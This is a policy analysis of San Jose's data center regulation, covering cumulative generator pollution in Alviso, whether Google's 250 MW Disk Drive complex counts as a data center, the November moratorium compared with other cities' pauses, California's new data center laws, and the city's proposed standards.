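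That was reasonable for one project, because it would take more than 250 sites like Microsoft's to match the effect of the roads. But each project can pass the same way, and nobody has to decide how many small additions are too many. If Alviso gets several diesel sites, the total could be much larger than the figures for Microsoft's site alone.

The air district's method also looks only at sources within 1,000 feet. That limit makes sense for a generator's routine exhaust, which thins out quickly with distance. But two sites half a mile apart may never appear in the same calculation, even if people living between them hear both and breathe exhaust from both during an outage. A review can also miss projects that come later. Commission staff wrote the Microsoft draft in 2021, four years before the council chose Prologis to develop 396 MW of data centers nearby.

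The strongest reason for a separate study is that a local grid failure could make many sites switch to backup power at once, whereas generator tests can take place on different days. Prologis's four buildings would have four times the capacity of Microsoft's site. If they used diesel generators without emission controls, those could release up to about 13 tons of nitrogen oxides in a five-hour outage, compared with about 170 pounds from gas generators like Microsoft's. A study of how that would affect Alviso could change which generators the city allows.

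A study could also cover pollution from generating the electricity. A 320 MW gas power plant stands beside Microsoft's site, and if new data centers cause it to run more often, people nearby will breathe more of its exhaust. The staff forecast included the plant's existing pollution but not any increase caused by the data center's demand. A commission committee ruled in 2020 that estimating pollution from the power supply would be burdensome and produce "information of questionable value." That may be true for one customer of a statewide grid, but it is less convincing for hundreds of megawatts of new demand around one plant.

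The study should begin with measurements in Alviso. The Microsoft forecast used background pollution readings from a monitor on Jackson Street, 5.5 miles away, and wind data from an airfield 6.5 miles away. A few months of local air monitoring would show whether those were good substitutes for local data. Engineers could then model all the generators running at once in different winds, measure noise inside homes at night, and compare the area's total demand for recycled water with the supply on a hot day.

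Residents also raised the issue of local heat in October. At 99 MW, the Great Oaks campus in south San Jose would give off about 1,300 watts of heat per square meter of land, more than the midday summer sun delivers. Microsoft's larger site would give off about 380. Wind carries much of this heat away, and the effect on nearby streets may be small. Temperature readings around existing data centers could settle the question fairly cheaply.

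A study probably wouldn't find that routine exhaust from sites like Microsoft's is dangerous. Even ten sites, each adding as much risk as Microsoft's does at its nearest home, would together cause about three extra cancers per million people. A study is much more likely to find problems with diesel generators during an outage or with noise at homes close to a site, and the city could study those first. In Alviso, Prologis wants to build on city-owned land, so the council could require the results before it completes the deal, whether or not it extends the moratorium.

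## Is Google's project in Alviso a data center?

A study of Alviso as a whole would have to include Google's complex, which would draw 250 MW, two and a half times as much as Microsoft's site. Judging by its equipment, the complex is almost certainly a data center, but the city does not define it as one as long as Google uses it as it says it will.

### The application and the city's test

Google applied on March 6, 2026 to demolish a warehouse and part of a parking lot on Disk Drive. It would replace them with up to three research and development buildings totaling about 483,000 square feet. The plans include a switching station and a substation with a capacity of 250 MW. The CPUC points out that this capacity is more than Marin County's average demand in 2024.

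A Google spokesperson repeatedly denied that the project is a data center, according to San José Spotlight's *Is Google hiding a data center project in North San Jose?* The company says the power is for computing labs where its engineers will develop chips. Google says that because no outside customer would depend on the labs, they don't need the backup power standard in data centers. At a community meeting on May 14, Bhavesh Parikh, a real estate director at Google, said the complex would use recycled water and mostly carbon-free energy.

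The city's definition of a data center covers only facilities that mainly rent server space to other companies. Google's project falls outside it if Google is the only user and the servers support its own chip work. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude a hall full of servers that ran only Google's search engine, because it is based on a facility's customers more than on the building itself.

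Google rents computing power to other companies through its cloud business, so the classification holds only as long as Google doesn't run that business at the Disk Drive site. If Google later moved customers' work there, the change would not be visible from the street. The city could make internal use a condition of the permit, but it would also need a way to verify it.

### What the plans show

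Residents and outside experts have mostly looked at the equipment. The blueprints show three transformers, several generator yards and multiple cooling towers. Kelly Abreu, an engineer who co-founded the nonprofit Mission Peak Conservancy, sees "row after row after row of stacks of hardware" and believes Google is using the research label to reduce opposition.

Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside who studies AI, told San José Spotlight that the blueprint "almost surely points to a data center." He allowed an exception for research that itself needs a data center, such as training AI models. He also said the site would be one of the largest data centers in California if all 250 MW were for this project. The CPUC's draft on the grid connection lists 250 MW as Google's forecast demand once the site is fully built, which largely settles whether all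 of that power is for the project.

The figures on the City of San José's project list support the same reading. Google's complex would use two to three times as much power per square foot as sites the city does call data centers.

| Site | City's label | Maximum power | Floor area (square feet) | Watts per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Disk Drive | Large energy-use project | 250 MW | 483,000 | 518 |
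| Microsoft, Alviso | Data center | 99 MW | 397,000 | 249 |
| Silver Creek Valley Road | Data center | 99 MW | 516,000 | 192 |
| Trade Zone Boulevard | Data center | 91 MW | 522,000 | 174 |
| Rue Ferrari | Large energy-use project | 49 MW | 300,000 | 163 |

Abreu says research buildings use a tenth as much energy as data centers. At a tenth of the power density of the three data centers in the table, a lab the size of Google's would draw about 8 to 12 MW, too little for the city to list it even as a large energy-use project.

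None of this shows that Google is lying about the chip work. To learn how a new AI chip performs at full scale, engineers have to run thousands of them together in racks for long periods, with heavy cooling. A lab built for this would be very hard to tell apart from a data center. Google also disclosed the power and the substation in a public application, so the accusation that it is hiding something goes too far on those points. The accusation is fairer when it concerns the servers, because the company has said little about what they will do.

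The CPUC's draft calls the project "a new 250 megawatt (MW) data center load" and treats it like earlier connections for STACK and Microsoft. Opponents can reasonably quote this, but it is weaker evidence than the blueprints because the CPUC was deciding how PG&E should connect a very large customer and refund its costs. That decision did not depend on whether Google rents out servers.

The generator yards are harder to reconcile with Google's account. The spokesperson said the site lacks "the standard backup power generation required for data centers," which doesn't rule out some generators, perhaps for alarms, pumps and a few labs. The California Energy Commission reviews generators only if their total capacity reaches 50 MW, so Google could back up almost a fifth of its load without any state review.

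A lack of full backup power would not prove that the site is an ordinary lab, either. A company training an AI model can save its progress regularly and resume after a power cut, so it needs generators less than a bank or a hospital does. Fewer generators would benefit people in Alviso whether or not the site is a data center.

### What depends on the label

Google's spokesperson said the company was seeking a site development permit, whereas a data center would need a special use permit. But according to the city's web page, large energy-use projects need a special use permit too. The same page, however, lists both of the city's large energy-use projects, Google's and the one on Rue Ferrari, under site development permits, so classifying a project as large energy-use rather than as a data center does seem to change the permit in practice.

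A site development permit depends mainly on the design of the buildings and grounds, while a special use permit also depends on whether the use itself would harm people nearby. The data center at 300 Holger Way needed a special use permit, according to the City of San José's *SP25-029 and ER25-243 300 Holger Way Data Center Project* (2026). Google would avoid a decision about such harm for a complex five times as large.

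The research route may also be faster. The city approved the Rue Ferrari project in three months but took more than a year to approve its large data centers. But the Rue Ferrari project amended an existing warehouse permit, so Google can't count on the same speed. Google's application was already four months old when the city listed it as under review in July.

So far the label has made less difference to what neighbors hear about the project, because Google presented it at a public meeting, but it could matter more in future. In June, the council committee asked staff for a clear notification process "for new data center projects" and did not mention large energy-use projects. If staff followed that wording literally, people living beside a small data center could be entitled to more notice than people living beside Google's 250 MW project.

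Environmental review may be the most important issue, although whether the project is called a data center affects it only indirectly. City planner Cort Hitchens told San José Spotlight that Google's project does not need a new environmental impact report. The city plans to rely on reports from 2000 and 2013. State rules require a new report if changes to a project or its surroundings, or important new information, point to significant effects that the old report missed or badly underestimated.

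Those rules are about physical effects, so calling the complex a data center would not automatically require a new report. But Hitchens said the conclusion was "based on the project description and information provided to the city," so it depends heavily on Google's description. If the complex used a constant 250 MW, and its electricity were as clean as the state assumed for Microsoft, it would cause about 205,000 metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions a year. Removing all the heat from that load by evaporation would take roughly 2.3 million gallons of water a day.

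The reports from 2000 and 2013 probably didn't consider anything like that for a research site. Microsoft's 99 MW project got its own full report. Residents probably have a better case for demanding a new report than for demanding that the city call the building a data center, because the report would have to describe the generators, cooling and noise either way.

### The pause and the new standards

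KQED described the November proposal as a pause on approving data centers, and Menconi described the measure the council passed as a temporary ban on "data center projects." If "data center" means what the city's website says it means, the pause does not cover Google's project.

That could have mattered even in a three-week pause. PG&E wants to start building Google's connection in January 2027 and have it running in December 2028, so Google has reason to want its city permit around the end of 2026. Masheika Allgood, who researches data centers and AI ethics, had already told San José Spotlight in August that the city was hard to trust because it was talking about standards while "still in the process of approving the largest data center" yet built in the Bay Area.

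The permanent standards are broader than the pause. The committee's instructions in June were about data centers, but by August the city was calling the rules the "Data Center and Large-Load Energy Projects Uniform Standards," according to San Jose Inside's *City of San Jose invites residents to help regulate data center development*. KQED also reports that the standards would apply to both data centers and large-load energy projects. So Google will probably have to meet them if the council adopts them before the city approves the company's application, unless the final text exempts projects already under review. Google's promise of "mostly" carbon-free energy may then not be enough, because the draft calls for carbon-neutral electricity.

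Whether a project is labeled a data center could still determine who rules on it. Chu (2026), in *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards*, reports that the commission unanimously backed the standards in November but wanted to approve new projects itself. If the council agrees and limits the change to data centers, Google's application would stay with the planning director.

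Councilmember David Cohen, whose district includes the site, says the definition is not important to him. "What's important is how are they going to power and cool the facility," he told San José Spotlight. A cooling tower makes the same noise whether or not the project is called a data center, but the classification helps determine which questions the city has to ask about the tower before approving it.

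### Would it help to know which sites run AI?

The city also does not ask developers whether a data center will run AI, though Angelina Cayabyab, the former air district employee, wants it to ask. Local News Matters reported in June that AI-focused data centers use significantly more energy and water than others.

That is a fair description of a typical AI building, whose chips draw far more power than ordinary servers in the same space. But AI does not necessarily use more per megawatt. Servers drawing 99 MW give off the same amount of heat whether they are training a model or storing photos, and the water needed to remove that heat depends on the cooling system. Once the city knows a site's maximum power, learning that it will run AI adds less information than Cayabyab suggests.

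Knowing whether the site will be used for AI would still help in estimating its power use. Training can keep processors close to full power for weeks, so an AI site may use more of its permitted maximum than a site whose load rises and falls with its customers' working day. The answer would also help the city judge the tax revenue it expects, which could drop if demand for AI did. Some residents also want to know because they object to AI itself.

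A yes-or-no answer on the application form would be unreliable, though. A landlord such as Equinix may not know what its tenants run, and tenants change. Google could answer either way, depending on whether testing AI chips counts as running AI. Allgood worries mainly that nobody has studied which chemicals data centers discharge or whether the city's treatment plant can remove them. To find out, the city would need a list of coolants and additives and regular samples from the sewer.

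It would be more useful to require each site to report its average and peak power, daily water use, cooling chemicals and generator hours. The draft standards already include sewer monitoring and regular reports on water and power, according to KQED. If the city published these reports, residents could see how a site operates without relying on anyone's description.

### Rules based on megawatts and equipment

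Several other governments use size to decide which data centers their rules cover. New York State's pause on environmental permits starts at 50 MW, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, and the City of Savannah, Georgia, proposed a moratorium starting at 10 MW. Google's complex is far above both thresholds, but both measures apply only to data centers. If a city combined either threshold with San Jose's definition of a data center, its rules would not cover Google's complex.

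The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) comes closer to solving the problem. The Oregon city's moratorium covers a data center that accounts for more than 20 percent of a site's floor area, construction value or electrical capacity, or more than 20 MW of that capacity. A company can't avoid the rules just by surrounding its servers with offices and labs. At Disk Drive, 20 MW would be only 8 percent of the power. The City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) limits that city's pause to "standalone, principal-use" projects, which could leave out computing that is part of a larger research site.

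Wording from the City of Paris, Texas, classifies data centers more by their equipment. Its "high-intensity" class includes AI data centers, high-performance computing, and other data centers that stand out for their electrical demand, cooling, generators or need for a substation. Google's labs would fit that description well, regardless of who used them.

San Jose could go further and drop the distinction. The city already describes large energy-use projects as usually drawing 20 MW or more. If it removed the word "usually" and required the same permit, notice and reports from every site that draws at least 20 MW, what Google calls its project would hardly matter. Separate rules for generators and cooling towers could apply to sites of any size. Developers would probably propose some buildings of 19 MW, just as they now propose 99 MW ones, so the city would have to add up the power demand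 of all the buildings on a site.

The drawback is that the same rules would cover chip factories and electric vehicle charging hubs, which the city also wants to attract. That seems acceptable for rules on noise, water and exhaust, which bother neighbors regardless of their source. It is less reasonable for fees meant to make up for how little a data center gives the city in return, because a factory may employ hundreds of people on the same amount of power. The city could account for this by basing those fees on permanent jobs per megawatt. Google would then have to say how many engineers will work at Disk Drive, which would also help show how much of the complex is a lab.

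## What did the November moratorium stop, and how does it compare with others?

San Jose's moratorium of November 17 probably did not delay any data centers. It halted approvals for about three weeks, when no large project seemed close to being approved. San Diego and Oakland each adopted a 45-day halt, and Seattle adopted a one-year halt. California law would let San Jose stop approvals for up to two years, as the city is already doing with new tobacco shops.

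### How a California city can halt a kind of building

A city usually needs months to change its zoning because the planning commission and the council must both hold hearings. Developers can use those months to get permits under the old rules. Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a council prevent this with an interim urgency ordinance. According to the text published by FindLaw, the council can skip the usual steps and temporarily ban a use that may conflict with a zoning or planning change the city is studying or intends to study within a reasonable time.

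The ordinance has to include a finding that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat. Four-fifths of the council must vote for it. The ban then lasts 45 days.

After public notice and a hearing, the council can extend the ban by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. Each extension needs another four-fifths vote. If the council gives notice and holds a hearing before the original vote, it can instead extend the ban once, by 22 months and 15 days. Either way, the ban can last up to two years in total. Ten days before the ban or any extension expires, the council must publish a report on what it has done about the problem.

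A council can't avoid the limit by passing a new ban when the old one ends. Any later ordinance covering the same property expires with the original, unless the council adopts it in response to a different event or set of circumstances.

San Jose has used nearly all the time the law allows for a moratorium on new tobacco shops. The council imposed a 45-day moratorium on November 4, 2025. The next month it voted unanimously to extend it from December 19, 2025 to November 3, 2027, according to Briefly's *San Jose extends ban on new tobacco retailers until November 2027*. The extension lasts exactly 22 months and 15 days, so the city seems to have used the single long extension the law allows. Existing shops can stay open and renew their permits while the city defers new applications and reviews its rules.

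Courts can strike down a moratorium if the city's findings don't show an immediate threat. Huntington Park, a small city in Los Angeles County, halted new charter schools after several people asked about opening them. A trial court sided with the city, but an appeals court struck down the ordinance because its findings mentioned inquiries but no pending applications (Abbott, 2019, *Mere inquiries about potential land uses is insufficient*).

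The California Attorney General (2023) discussed the case in a letter warning cities not to use urgency ordinances to block housing. According to the letter, courts have generally found an immediate threat where a development was about to be approved. In a Redding case, the threat was immediate enough because the city would otherwise have approved a permit within 30 days.

San Jose officials had said in August that new applications were unlikely to win approval before the standards were in place. A developer's lawyer could quote them to argue that the city faced no immediate threat.

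San Jose would still have a better case than Huntington Park did, because it had six data center applications under review in July, the month it approved 300 Holger Way. But a court might want evidence that another approval was weeks away, not just that applications existed.

### What the council passed on November 17

KQED described the proposal as a pause on approving "any" data centers, so it covered data centers of every size. The pause was to last until the council approved the permanent standards, which the council expected to do on December 8.

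The pause did not affect projects that already had permits, and it did not stop the Energy Commission from reviewing others or PG&E from building connections. It probably did not cover Google's complex on Disk Drive either.

The legal form of the pause is less clear. Focal News' *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers* (2026) called the proposal an urgency ordinance, while KQED wrote that it would "effectively serve as a pledge" not to consider projects until the standards were approved.

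KQED's description fits better with Councilmember Pamela Campos's December 7 request for a further moratorium of 45 days, the length of a new interim ordinance. If the November measure had been an ordinance under section 65858, it could have run until January 1, and the council would have had to extend it to go beyond that date. If it was a pledge, the council still has the full two years available.

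The council can adopt a pledge without proving an immediate threat. But a pledge gives residents less security, because a simple majority could probably drop it at any time. It also gives the planning director, who decides most data center permits, less legal backing for delaying an application that meets the existing rules.

It is unclear whether Campos needs eight votes or nine. An ordinance under section 65858 needs four-fifths of the council's eleven members, which means nine votes. The threshold for her proposal is eight, which would be enough under a two-thirds rule. San Jose may be relying on its own charter, but section 65858 expressly covers charter cities. If the moratorium passed with exactly eight votes, a developer could argue that it was invalid.

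### Did it delay anything?

The moratorium ran from November 17 to December 8, which included Thanksgiving, so the city would have had few working days to approve a project even without it. The newest application on the city's July list was four months old when the moratorium began, and the city's large sites had all taken more than a year to approve. The Orchard Parkway project also needed an environmental report from the Energy Commission.

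A small project in an existing building, like the one at Holger Way, could have moved faster, but the pause would still have delayed its approval by only a few weeks. The main effect of the pause would have been to make the project meet the new standards, if the council adopted them and applied them to pending applications.

Mahan wanted the three-week pause to keep projects from being approved under the old rules. A short pause can do that if it lasts until the new rules take effect. Three weeks was too short for the study that Mothers Out Front wanted, but Mahan had not offered the pause for that purpose.

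The moratorium may have been due to end before the new standards took effect. KQED's headline said the pause would last until the standards "take effect," while the article said it would last until the council approved them. An ordinary city ordinance in California usually takes effect 30 days after its final passage. If the standards are adopted as an ordinary ordinance, they will not apply until January, and a pause that ended with the vote would leave a gap of at least a month. The council could close the gap by continuing the pause until the standards take effect, or by applying them to every project that does not yet have a permit.

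### Pauses in other cities

San Jose's pause was shorter than those in most other cities.

| City | Adopted in 2026 | Initial length | Minimum size | Effect on projects already proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | November 17 | About three weeks | None | No approvals |
| San Diego | October 27 | 45 days | None reported | No permits or approvals |
| Oakland | October 6 | 45 days | None reported | Not given |
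| Gilroy | Mid-September | Not given | Not given | Too late for Amazon's approved project |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | July 27 | 120 days | 20 MW, or 20 percent of a site | Earlier applications can continue |
| Seattle | After April | One year | About 20 MW | Unclear for one recent application |

San Francisco was considering a moratorium in September, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*.

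KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) traces the vote to the previous week, when a local developer floated the idea of a data center on a Navy site near Old Town. Mayor Todd Gloria called the halt "a necessary and responsible step," according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). The Navy site proposal was only an idea, not an application, so San Diego's ordinance might have the same weakness as Huntington Park's unless the city had other projects close to approval.

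Oakley, in the East Bay, may have been in a similar position in April. The Real Deal's *East Bay city hits pause on data center development* (2026) reports that the city's moratorium came after the developer JB2 Partners withdrew a data center plan following residents' complaints about power and water. The city may therefore have had no pending application to cite. It also had less reason to fear a lawsuit, since the company with the most to gain from suing had already withdrawn.

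Oakley's staff wanted the city's planning commission to use the moratorium to prepare a detailed analysis of data centers and ways to regulate them, according to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Agrees to Urgency Ordinance for Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Oakland's council also voted 7–0 to adopt a moratorium while the city considered regulations, Russell (2026) reports in *Oakland becomes latest in Bay Area to enact moratorium*.

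Gilroy, about 30 miles south of San Jose, temporarily banned new data centers too late to affect the Amazon project that had upset people. Albanese (2026), in *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers*, describes the ban as an attempt to fix a process that let the project through without public input. Gilroy's community development director had approved the 438,000-square-foot data center without planning commission or council review, according to San Jose Inside, and construction had started the year before the ban. San Jose holds a public hearing on such permits, but an appointed official usually makes the decision there too.

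#### Seattle's one-year pause

Seattle's moratorium is much closer to what San Jose's organizers want. The council adopted it unanimously after four companies approached the city's electric utility about building five data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW. According to the council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, departments will use the time to study effects on the grid, water, electricity rates, land use, jobs and public health. The council can extend the pause by six months.

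The pause covers facilities with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly 20 MW, that mainly store and process data and need uninterruptible power. Councilmember Eddie Lin, its main sponsor, wanted to protect smaller data centers that serve hospitals, universities and 911 call centers. San Jose's pause made no such distinction, but it lasted three weeks, so this was less of a problem than it would be over a year.

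GeekWire reports that Seattle also exempted about 30 existing data centers, letting each expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). If all of them expanded by the full amount, they would add about 600 MVA, well above the 369 MW of proposals that led to the moratorium. That is very unlikely, because many of the sites are small and the utility might not have the power, but the exemption could still allow a fair amount of growth before the study is finished.

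Digital Realty, a large data center company, applied for a site in downtown Seattle 11 days before the vote. GeekWire expected permitting officials, and possibly the courts, to decide whether the moratorium could stop the project. The question is harder in Washington than it would be in California. Washington developers can secure the right to build under existing rules by filing a complete building permit application, while California developers usually have to get the permit and do substantial work in reliance on it.

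San Jose can therefore generally apply new standards to pending applications, with or without a moratorium. This weakens the argument that developers could escape the rules by rushing to apply. To avoid the new standards, they would have to get approval, and in most cases start building, before the standards took effect. A moratorium can prevent that, but the city needs it only until the standards apply.

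#### What happened after a pause

Monterey Park, east of Los Angeles, went from a pause to a permanent ban. In January 2026 the council stopped processing data center applications in one business district, including those already pending, and later extended the halt citywide. Voters then backed Measure NDC, short for "No Data Centers," in the June primary, according to *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear* (2026).

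Monterey Park's pause kept the city from approving a project before the vote, but it probably did not cause the result. Residents had been campaigning since 2024, when a developer tried to open a data center about 500 feet from homes. Even so, Monterey Park helps explain why developers may doubt that a halt will be temporary. A longer pause in San Jose would also give opponents time to organize a ballot measure, though they would have to persuade many more voters.

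Hillsboro and Cleveland both stopped work on new projects for several months while they reviewed their rules. Hillsboro's pause ran for 120 days, to November 24. Cleveland's was to last until October 16, and its council could extend it by up to three months. San Jose spent a similar period drafting its standards, but it kept processing applications until the last three weeks.

San Antonio's council decided against a pause proposed by Councilman Ric Galvan, whose district has the most data center construction, and chose to amend its zoning codes instead, according to the San Antonio Current. San Jose took much the same approach through the summer and early fall. This approach works well enough if no important project wins approval while staff are writing the rules, but a council can't know in advance whether one will.

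### What California's new laws leave to cities

Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center laws on September 21. Three cover electricity costs, three cover disclosure, and one covers environmental review.

| Law | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| SB 886 | Data centers pay for grid connections, with limits on refunds and a fee for leaving early |
| AB 2383 | Data centers pay for the additional power generation they need |
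| SB 1168 | Data centers pay their share of the cost of power bought to serve them |
| AB 2469 | Developers disclose projected water use before a city can approve a new or expanded data center |
| AB 2619 | Operators report their water sources and consumption |
| AB 1577 | Data centers meet new reporting requirements |
| SB 887 | Data centers lose blanket exemptions from environmental review |

The bills passed by comfortable majorities. SB 887 passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 42 to 10, according to *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of State Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom had vetoed a water disclosure bill the year before, citing possible effects on businesses and consumers. By the time he signed a similar one, public opinion was strongly against the industry. Maxwell cites a July poll by the Public Policy Institute of California in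 which nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed building an AI data center in their community.

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google and Microsoft, argued that more regulation could make California less competitive. This argument seems most plausible for the laws on electricity costs, which could add millions of dollars to the cost of a large project. Estimating a building's water use costs little by comparison, and a developer has to do it anyway to design the cooling system.

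CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* (2026) overstates what cities gained. The state's utility regulator, not city councils, will carry out the rules on electricity costs. The water laws give cities better information, but a city that dislikes a developer's estimate still has to use its own permit powers to act on it. As Maxwell describes them, the laws do not regulate where data centers can go, how close they can be to homes, how much noise they can make or what they must pay a city in return for approval. San Jose's standards are meant to address such questions.

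SB 887 could make the biggest difference to how San Jose approves projects. The city approved Holger Way under an exemption, but a similar project would now probably need a review. Projects that meet state standards for water and energy conservation can get a faster review.

How much the law covers depends on its definition of a data center. An earlier version, analyzed by the California Legislature, applied to large-scale energy consumers that require uninterrupted power. If the final law uses the same test, some small sites may fall outside it, and Google might argue that its Alviso complex does too because it lacks standard backup power. Falling outside the law would matter less for Google's project because the city plans to rely on old environmental reports rather than a blanket exemption.

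San Jose Inside counts at least 26 local resolutions, moratoriums or bans that California communities have passed or proposed since June. Some came before Newsom signed the new laws, so the count does not prove that cities found the laws inadequate. But San Diego, Oakland and San Jose all adopted pauses afterward, which suggests that the laws did not settle their residents' concerns.

#### The weeks before January 1

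California laws signed in the fall normally take effect on January 1, so a data center that San Jose approved in December could avoid the new state rules on environmental review and water disclosure. If the November pause ended on December 8, the city would still have more than three weeks to approve projects under the old rules.

Campos's 45-day moratorium would close that gap. If the council adopted it on December 8, it would run until January 22. By then the state laws should be in force, and the city's own standards probably would be too. This is a stronger reason for a short extension than finishing a study, since nobody could measure and model the combined effects of data centers in Alviso in 45 days.

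Few projects are likely to be ready for approval in December, so the benefit may be small, but the drawbacks would be small too.

### What a longer pause could achieve, and what it would cost

A year-long pause could give the city time to complete the study residents want, as long as the city commissioned it at the start. Section 65858 allows an initial 45 days plus an extension of 10 months and 15 days, about a year in total, and the council would have to vote again to go further. Seattle has ordered its studies and expects permanent zoning rules by early 2027. San Jose's November pause came with no comparable study, so extending it without ordering one would mostly have postponed the dispute.

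The city would lose some tax revenue if a pause made data centers open later. It estimates that a 99 MW site would bring in $3.5 million to $6.4 million a year, so each site would cost the city about $430,000 to $790,000 in lost revenue with a 45-day delay, or $7 million to $13 million with a two-year delay. The actual loss could be much lower, because many large projects may have to wait until mid-2028 for power anyway.

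Developers could also build elsewhere. Councilwoman Misty Spears made this argument in San Antonio, warning that a halt could limit private investment and well-paid jobs (City of San Antonio, *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The pauses are too recent to show how often developers move their projects. In Seattle, neither Amazon nor Microsoft had data centers inside the city. GeekWire notes that Amazon's are concentrated in Oregon and Microsoft's in Quincy, a small town in central Washington with cheap hydroelectric power. The companies chose those locations long before Seattle's moratorium, probably because of power and land.

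San Jose attracts developers who want to be near customers in Silicon Valley. They have fewer alternatives because Santa Clara is short of grid capacity and Gilroy and Oakland have adopted their own pauses, so some would probably wait out a halt of a few months. A two-year halt would be more likely to drive them away, especially if they expected it to end in a permanent ban.

A longer moratorium also carries more legal risk. A 45-day ordinance would probably expire before a court ruled on it, so a developer would gain little by suing. A company facing a year or two of delay would have more reason to challenge the finding of an immediate threat, though winning compensation for the delay alone would be harder. In 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to pay landowners.

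The three downtown projects would complicate any extension of the moratorium because together they include 1,900 apartments. State law sets a stricter test for extending a moratorium that blocks projects in which apartments make up at least a third of the floor area. The council would need substantial evidence that continuing to approve such housing would cause a specific harm to health or safety, and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. San Jose could avoid most of this problem by exempting mixed housing projects from the extension, but residents of those apartments would live closer to the servers and generators than almost anyone else in the city.

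## What would the proposed standards require, and are they strong enough?

The proposed standards would require data centers in San Jose to use renewable electricity, save drinking water, reduce noise from their machinery and pay toward affordable housing. The city has already imposed several of these requirements on a few developers, and the standards would extend them to every developer. The standards look weakest on exhaust during a long power cut and noise at nearby homes, the problems most likely to affect neighbors.

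KQED describes the standards as a minimum, so the city could still ask a developer for more. KQED's summaries list the rules but not the limits they set, and the effect of most rules depends on those limits. The limits would matter for the 99 MW proposal for 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road, which would probably have to comply because a council committee backed reassessing pending projects under the new rules. The City of San José's entry for the project gives neither the generators' fuel nor the cooling method.

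### How the draft changed

In June, the committee told staff to cover energy, water, air quality, generators, noise, greenhouse gases and notice to neighbors in the standards. The list did not include housing fees or union labor. Accounts published since then emphasize different rules.

| Subject | October draft | November accounts | December summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Not listed | Carbon-neutral | Renewable |
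| Water | Recycled water | Sewer monitoring, regular usage reports | Recycled water or low-water cooling |
| Generators | Limits on running them for tests and maintenance | Not listed | Not listed |
| Noise | Sound dampeners | Not listed | Sound dampeners |
| Appearance | Better design | Public space improvements | Not listed |
| Housing | Developer fees | Developer contributions | Developer fees |
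| Labor | Not listed | Union labor | Not listed |

The October column comes from KQED. The November column combines KQED's list with Focal News's report of the framework Mahan described. None of these lists is complete, so a rule missing from one column may still be in the draft.

The clearest change is about water. The October summary mentioned only recycled water, but by December a developer could choose low-water cooling instead. This makes sense because an air-cooled building has little use for recycled water, though it could also be a concession to developers.

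### Electricity

"Carbon-neutral" and "renewable" can mean different things. Nuclear plants and large dams emit very little carbon, but California doesn't count their power as renewable. Under a loose definition of "carbon-neutral," a company could use power from a gas plant and pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. The standard would therefore be stricter if the final text requires renewable power.

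It would also go beyond state law, which doesn't require all retail electricity to be renewable or carbon-free until 2045. But developers could comply fairly easily, because San José Clean Energy already sells a fully renewable option. If that option cost half a cent more per kilowatt-hour, the Silver Creek site would pay about $4.3 million more a year if it ran constantly at full power. That is a significant cost, within the range of the taxes the city expects to collect from a site this size, but it probably wouldn't stop the project.

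The rule would do more for the climate if the clean power had to be available when the data center used it. A company can buy enough solar power to match its yearly use and still depend on gas plants at night. If its solar farms produced power for ten hours a day, a data center with a steady load would use more than half of its electricity in the other fourteen. Montgomery County's *Data Centers Renewable Energy amendment*, a discussion draft from Maryland, would require carbon-free power matched to consumption hour by hour. That would cost more, since developers would need batteries or power from plants that run at night.

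### Backup generators

State rules already limit each diesel generator to 50 hours a year of tests and maintenance, so a city limit of 50 hours would change nothing. San Jose has held one data center to the equivalent of about 12 hours per engine. If the Silver Creek site used diesel engines as dirty as Microsoft's are expected to be during short tests, running all of them at full power for 50 hours would release about 30 tons of nitrogen oxides, while 12 hours would release about 7 tons. Both figures are overestimates, because operators often test engines at partial power.

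The proposed limit on generator testing would not apply in an emergency, and a five-hour outage could add about 3 tons of emissions from the same generators. Residents and environmental groups object that the standards do too little about exhaust from diesel and gas generators, and they are probably right about outages. A rule on the type of generator would help more than a rule on testing hours.

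Tucson, Arizona, offers a possible model. Its *Proposed Large Scale Data Center Regulations* would require both generators and batteries, with enough storage to run the data center for two hours at its typical load. Any high-emitting generators would have to meet the Tier 4 exhaust standard or run on natural gas or dual fuel.

If the Silver Creek site typically drew 77 megawatts, as the city expects of Microsoft's site, two hours of backup power would require about 154 megawatt-hours of battery storage. At an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost nearly $40 million, while a data center of this size can cost $1 billion or more to build. The batteries would cover outages of up to two hours and cut the generators' running time in a five-hour outage by 40 percent.

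### Water and cooling

"Low-water cooling" needs a numeric limit. If the Silver Creek site removed all its heat by evaporation, it would use about 950,000 gallons of water a day, the same as 4,500 households. If it used water at the same rate per megawatt as the research building on Rue Ferrari, it would use about 53,000 gallons a day, the same as 250 households. Without a limit, a developer could call many systems between those two levels "low-water."

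Under the new state law AB 2469, San Jose will get each developer's projected water use before it approves a data center, and it could write that figure into the permit as a maximum. Developers would then have good reason to estimate carefully, and the city could check the regular usage reports the standards require against that limit. Another law, AB 2619, already requires operators to report their water use, so the city's reports will be most useful if they are more frequent or public.

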